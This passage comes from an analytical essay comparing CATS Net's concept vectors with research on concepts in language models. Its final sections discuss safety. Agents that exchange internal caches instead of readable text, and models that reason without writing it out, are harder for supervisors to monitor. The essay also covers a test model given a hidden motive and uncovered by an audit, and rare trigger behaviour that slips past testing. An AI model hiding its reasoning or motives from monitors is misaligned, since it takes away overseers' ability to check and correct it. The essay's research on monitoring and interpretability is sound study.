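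where *I* is how many bits of information the category gives about which item is meant, *D* is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their category, and *β* sets the balance between the two. If eight items form two categories of four, learning the category halves the possibilities, so *I* is one bit. A low *L* means that few bits buy tight categories. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

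This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the researchers formed the models' groups with *k*-means, which searches for groups with a small *D*. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so the researchers apparently calculated their *D* from distances between the model's vectors too. People didn't form their categories to keep those distances small, so the human categories would score worse even if people compressed just as much as the models. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it relies on internal distances, and a model's answers can be much more human-like than its internal distances, as Qwen2-VL's were.

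The study needed access to models' internal vectors, so it could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Guo and colleagues do not report testing CATS Net for typicality, although they could check whether its "yes" score is higher for photographs that people find typical. On the evidence so far, language models' concepts of everyday objects resemble people's at least as closely as CATS Net's do.

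### Do the concepts come from perception?

A model trained on text learns about the senses from what people have written. To test how much it can learn this way, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings by thousands of people. The ratings covered 18 aspects of meaning. Seven were not directly about the body, such as how exciting a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Six were about the senses, and five were about movements of body parts, such as the hands.

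GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images. For each model and aspect, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 cases for the non-bodily aspects, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the cases without a shortfall in the senses and movement.

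Learning from images seemed to help. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for the aspects that people's ratings tie most closely to vision. The strength of that tie accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that the correlation with human ratings of how much people experience something by sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Ratings for touch also improved, although GPT-4 has no sense of touch.

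But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model to separate the causes. GPT-3.5's visual ratings were unusually poor, which left more room for improvement. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3, which performed comparably to GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion that language models handle emotion better than the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so its result suggests that better training on text can produce much of the same improvement.

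The ratings also measure knowledge about perception, not perception itself. When the researchers asked the model how much it experienced things through the senses, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked instead how much human beings do. Someone born without a sense of smell could correctly rate roses as strongly scented, so a good score doesn't show where a concept came from. A poor score is more informative because it shows that the model didn't learn from text some of what people learn through their bodies.

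The remaining gap between models and people looks larger on some tasks than on others. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text form a stable arrangement of concepts, which predicts people's judgements and matches brain activity. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, using 21 frontier and open models. It found a large and consistent difference between people and models in how they ground abstract concepts in bodily, emotional and other experience. This may be consistent with the good ratings for emotion that Xu and colleagues found, because a rating question names the aspect to consider, while a property list depends on what the model mentions unprompted. The result also shows that the differences are not limited to the models of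 2023.

This evidence doesn't refute Guo and colleagues' more modest claim, because a system that learned from vast amounts of human writing can't show how concepts arise before words, however human-like its concepts are. CATS Net comes closer because its main training uses no words, but it still depends on human labels. The networks that learn from unlabelled images and sound are better suited to this question than either CATS Net or a language model.

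### Can a model learn a concept that has no name?

Experiments with made-up words test whether a language model can go beyond the concepts in its vocabulary. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used a task in which people had to work out what makes an object "wudsy". The learner sees a small set of objects, such as a medium blue rectangle and a large green circle, and decides which are wudsy. It then gets the right answers and moves on to the next set. After 25 sets, it has judged about 75 objects.

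Of the 112 rules, 34 depend only on an object's own features, as in "blue or small". The other 78 also require comparing the object with others in the set, as in "the only blue object". The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

| | Rules about one object | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

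The models reached these scores using only the examples in their prompts, without any change to their weights. It is less clear whether they found the intended rules. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, its final answer was equivalent to the true one for 44 per cent of the simpler rules and for none of those that compare objects. When the true rule was "blue or small", for example, it gave "small (triangle or rectangle)". It did apply the rules it stated, since about 96 per cent of its labels agreed with them. Nobody has comparable data on the rules people would state.

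This is close to CATS Net's own task, since in both a category starts out with no meaning and gains it through yes/no feedback. The language model can handle relations that CATS Net can't, because CATS Net processes each photograph separately and can't compare it with others in a set. But the language model received its objects as text, with features such as "blue" and "rectangle" already named, so it only had to combine them. CATS Net has to find useful mixtures of unnamed features in a photograph.

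A language model can also pick up a concept from positive examples alone. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave small open models lists of four words from one category, such as four birds. The models then assigned a higher probability to other members of the category. To explain how, the researchers measured how much the first three words changed the model's internal vector for the fourth. They found that they could predict this change, *d*, from the average of the four words' ordinary vectors *t*:

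*d* ≈ *A* · (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄) / 4

The table of weights *A* is the same for every list. It strengthens features that are often worth sharing, such as being a bird, and weakens those that rarely are, such as having a vowel as the second letter. On new lists, the prediction reached more than 80 per cent of the highest possible score at most layers. It also worked for categories that the researchers left out when fitting *A*. A more flexible formula did no better.

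On this account, the language model, like CATS Net, keeps its features fixed and represents a new category by which of those features count. To learn a category from a few pictures, CATS Net needs counterexamples and must train a new vector, while the language model needs only four words. But nearly all the categories in this experiment were familiar, such as birds or prime numbers, so the model may have been finding a concept it already had. The researchers say that categories people make up for the occasion still need testing. "Things to save from a fire" is one such category.

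Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested models on an arrangement of words that they could not have known beforehand. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave each model a long list of words produced by stepping at random between neighbouring squares. Ordinary English gives no reason to place "city" near "wing", but the models' internal vectors gradually changed to reflect the grid.

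The models could rarely use what they had learned. The researchers added examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. On a 4 by 4 grid, the open models were right about 40 per cent of the time. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates, some models passed 75 per cent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Frontier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable.

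In the grid test, the language models formed a new structure but could not apply it reliably, which separates the two abilities that Guo and colleagues distinguish. CATS Net can't form a concept without being able to apply it in the yes/no task, because training shapes each concept vector by how well it works there. Whether the vector would help with any other task is unknown. The grid test is also more demanding than any published experiment on CATS Net.

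Together, these studies contradict the claim that language models can't acquire new concepts, if "new" means that the category had no name in their training. They don't show that a model can pick out a new category on its own, because the experimenters chose every rule, list and grid. The evidence for CATS Net is no better on this point, because people chose its categories too.

A direct comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could photograph specially made objects that have no name and give a current multimodal model the same two examples and 99 counterexamples that CATS Net gets. Both systems would then answer "yes" or "no" for new photographs.

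### Systems that see, act and prove theorems

Many of the models in these studies are old. Du and colleagues' main results come from ChatGPT-3.5 and the first Gemini, and Xu and colleagues collected their GPT-4 ratings in 2023. The leading systems of late 2026 accept images, work as agents and produce new mathematics. Each ability weakens a different part of the claim.

A language model that also takes images as input can learn how things look from images as well as words. But its training usually pairs images with text, so this ability doesn't show that it could have formed its visual concepts without words.

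Agents come closer to learning from experience. An agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again gets feedback on its own actions, which CATS Net does not. If the agent noticed that several failures had a common cause, made up a label for them in its notes and used the label to fix later ones, it would have formed a concept from experience by the functional standard that Guo and colleagues apply to CATS Net. To show this, researchers would have to remove the label from the notes and see whether later work suffered, because the agent could have completed the task by fixing each failure separately. Without notes or further training, the agent would lose whatever it learned at the end of the session.

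New mathematics produced by language models is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the idea that they only rearrange what people have already said. Mathematicians often make progress by defining a new kind of object, and a definition that makes a hard proof possible is a new concept in a strong sense. But a proof can be correct and new while only combining familiar concepts in an unfamiliar order. To find out whether a proof contains a new concept, someone has to look for definitions that are not in earlier work, then check whether the argument needs them and whether they help with other problems. Even a clear case would not refute Guo and colleagues' narrower point, because a mathematical definition can come entirely from symbols, without sensory input.

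## What do the authors expect next, and what does it mean for safety?

Guo and colleagues' most specific stated plan is to add hearing and language to CATS Net. They expect the kinds of input to constrain one another and so sharpen the boundaries between concepts. For example, a fox and a small dog can look alike in a photograph but sound different. The researchers also hope the combination will support more abstract concepts.

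Guo and colleagues also hope to capture knowledge that people find hard to put into words. An experienced mushroom picker, for example, may recognise an edible species at a glance without being able to list its features. They write that such expertise "can now be computationally instantiated", but their experiments don't show this, because every category in them already had an ordinary name. The design does suit the purpose, since the picker would only have to sort photographs into "yes" and "no", and training would look for a vector that reproduces the sorting. Another network could then use that vector after translation, but another picker couldn't use it to learn the skill.

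The researchers also hope that groups of AI agents can match their separately formed concepts step by step. But if an agent keeps learning, its weights change, and its old vectors and every translator fitted to them may stop working. The teacher–student experiment doesn't test this, because Guo and colleagues never retrain a network after fitting a translator to it.

Shan Yu suggested to Lu that AI able to form new concepts by itself could eventually help with scientific exploration. Cui reports that unnamed experts on the team hope it will help with both scientific exploration and complex decisions. Yu also told Lu that keeping such systems aligned with human values will be a key question for the next stage of research.

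The paper does not study safety. One of its headings includes the phrase "human alignment", but this means that the network's distances between concepts correlate with people's. Two people can agree that a knife is more like a fork than like a horse and still want the knife for different purposes. CATS Net has no purposes of its own, since it only outputs yes or no to a question that someone else has chosen.

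Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted only two papers citing the article by June 2026, and no one seems to have published a replication or extension of CATS Net.

### Checking a concept by what it does

Yu's question becomes practical once a network has a concept that people lack. For example, several hospitals might use networks to examine photographs of moles. One network might form a vector for a group of moles that doctors have never distinguished, and pass it to the others. If the group is an early sign of cancer, patients at all the hospitals benefit. But the vector may mainly reflect the ruler that doctors place beside moles that already worry them, and then every hospital gets the same mistake. Doctors couldn't tell which had happened by looking at the vector, because they would see only 20 numbers that mean nothing to them.

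To find out what a vector means, someone has to put it into the network and see what the network does. Studying the numbers more closely would not help because, as Chen and colleagues write of SEA-net, a symbol gets its meaning from how it configures the network.

CATS Net makes it very easy to test what a concept vector does, because a vector is only used to sort pictures and researchers can try it on the 50,000 labelled validation pictures in ImageNet-1k. If a vector produces a "yes" for 46 of the 50 lifeboats, 31 of the 50 canoes and hardly anything else, it is a detector for small boats. A researcher can find this out without understanding the CA module or knowing whether the vector came from training, another network or an attacker.

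Anyone who checks what a vector does in the teacher has to repeat the check in the student after translation. If the teacher gets 95 per cent of the test pictures right and a student using the translated vector gets 73 per cent right, the two must disagree on at least 22 per cent of them. What the vector does in the teacher is then a poor guide to what it does in the student.

Rare behaviour can also escape the count. Suppose a vector also produces a "yes" for any picture that contains a certain sticker, and one picture in 100,000 contains it. The probability that a random sample of 50,000 pictures includes no sticker is

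(1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the test would probably miss it. In CATS Net, the fixed modules limit what 20 numbers can hide in this way. A larger message gives much more room.

### When there is no label to count by

The lifeboat test works because people have already sorted the pictures. Suppose a vector produces a "yes" for five pictures in each of 200 categories. Its functional entropy, which Guo and colleagues use to measure selectivity, is log 200 = 5.30, not far below the maximum of 6.91. By their interpretation, the vector can't represent any specific category in the collection. That is true, but all 1,000 pictures might show light reflecting off a wet surface. Functional entropy can't distinguish a coherent concept that cuts across the categories from an unrelated set of pictures.

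People can still look at the pictures and guess what the concept is. If a researcher suspects it is wet surfaces, she can sort new photographs by that rule and compare her answers with the network's. If they agree on 90 per cent, the other 10 per cent could be the network's mistakes, or its concept could be slightly different from hers. For lifeboats, the labels would show which, but here the network's own answers are the only definition of the concept, so there is nothing to check them against.

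Outside facts can help test whether a concept is useful, but not what it responds to. Doctors could follow the patients with the unfamiliar kind of mole and see how many develop cancer. But the concept's vector might be responding to a ruler in the photograph, which could predict cancer quite well because doctors put rulers beside the moles they suspect. The vector would then fail as soon as a clinic photographed every mole with a ruler.

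### Agents that skip the text

Systems built from several language models normally avoid this problem because the models send each other text, which people can also read. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents in every deployed system of this kind communicate in natural language, the one representation that all models share. Researchers are now testing ways for models to send each other their internal numbers instead.

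Methods usually send the KV cache. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a "key" and a "value" for every token (a word or part of a word). These are lists of numbers that the model uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens, and the cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Some methods send hidden states, which *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the field, defines as the outputs of complete layers.

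A cache is enormous compared with a concept vector. In a model with 32 layers, each with 8 groups of keys and values and 128 numbers per list, every token adds

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536

numbers. A message of 1,000 tokens therefore contains about 65 million numbers, where CATS Net sends 20.

LatentMAS passes the complete cache between copies of the same model, so the second copy can continue as if it had done the first one's work. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes joining the sender's cache and the receiver's own instructions into one continuous sequence, with the positions renumbered to match. This works because a model generates its next word from the stored keys and values, not from the words that produced them. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that LatentMAS is consistently more accurate than passing text on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming, without extra training.

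Different models need a translator, as different CATS Nets do. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) writes the step as

*C̃*_receiver = *T*(*C*_sender)

where *C* is a cache and *T* is a learned conversion. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, made the converter much smaller by translating keys and values together and compressing them. In early experiments where both models had the same context, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than an earlier converter of 956 megabytes. For models with different contexts, the converter sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. Here the method raised the share of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and ran 8.5 times as fast as communication by text.

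These gains may not appear in every setting. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study in which internal messages performed as well as text but never better. It also cites an audit showing that a system's overall accuracy doesn't reveal how much the internal message contributed, so agents can seem to communicate when little passes between them. Replacing the message with one about something else would show how much its content matters, as with the vectors passed between CATS Nets.

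A supervisor can no longer read what the agents send each other, which matters for safety. *KVMARK* addresses a narrower risk by proposing a watermark that would reveal whether someone altered a cache on its way between agents. The watermark can show that a cache arrived unchanged, but not what the cache will make the receiving agent do.

Even where agents still use text, it is becoming a less complete record of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from his employer, Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also says OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

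### Putting internal activity into words

If more of the work happens in numbers, supervisors need a way to turn the numbers back into language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model for this purpose. One receives an activation *h*, a list of internal numbers from the model under study, and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the list as *ĥ*. Training reduces the error

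‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

so nobody has to supply a correct description. The researchers score the result by the share of variation it recovers, from 0 for always guessing the average list to 1 for a perfect copy. After initial practice on summaries of text, the pair typically scores 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies resemble the CATS Net teacher and student, except that they have to communicate in text. They might still develop a private code within the text, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The activations rebuilt from these altered descriptions were only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

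Another test checked whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse and a house, converted the change back into numbers and added them to the model's activity. About half the time, the new ending matched the edited description.

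Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, also describes an audit of a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Using the descriptions, and without access to the training data that had caused the motive, an automated auditor identified it in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. This was still a clear improvement, as the auditor succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts with other tools.

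The descriptions can also be false. When the model processed a text about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against the text. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the method writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

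A concept without a name is particularly hard to describe. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the description misses 20 to 40 per cent of the variation. Some of that may be unimportant, but it could include the very things that are hard to say in existing words. Other tools have versions of the same problem. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about activations, using examples paired with answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such training is limited to cases where researchers can find out what an activation contains. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved "lens" that more reliably picks out the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. It expresses them as tokens from the model's vocabulary, so an unnamed concept could appear only as a set of related words.

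Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already bases monitors of its working systems on such tools, though his team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from complete reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

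CATS Net could serve as a test bed for these tools, because researchers can check what its vectors do. One model would describe a concept vector in words, and another would turn the words back into a vector. Researchers would score the pair by how often CATS Net gives the same answer about a photograph with the rebuilt vector as with the original. They could train the pair on most of the 1,000 ImageNet vectors, then test it on the rest with the categories' names excluded from the descriptions. If "a small boat with high sides and a rope along the edge" produced a working lifeboat detector, the description would have captured the concept without naming it.
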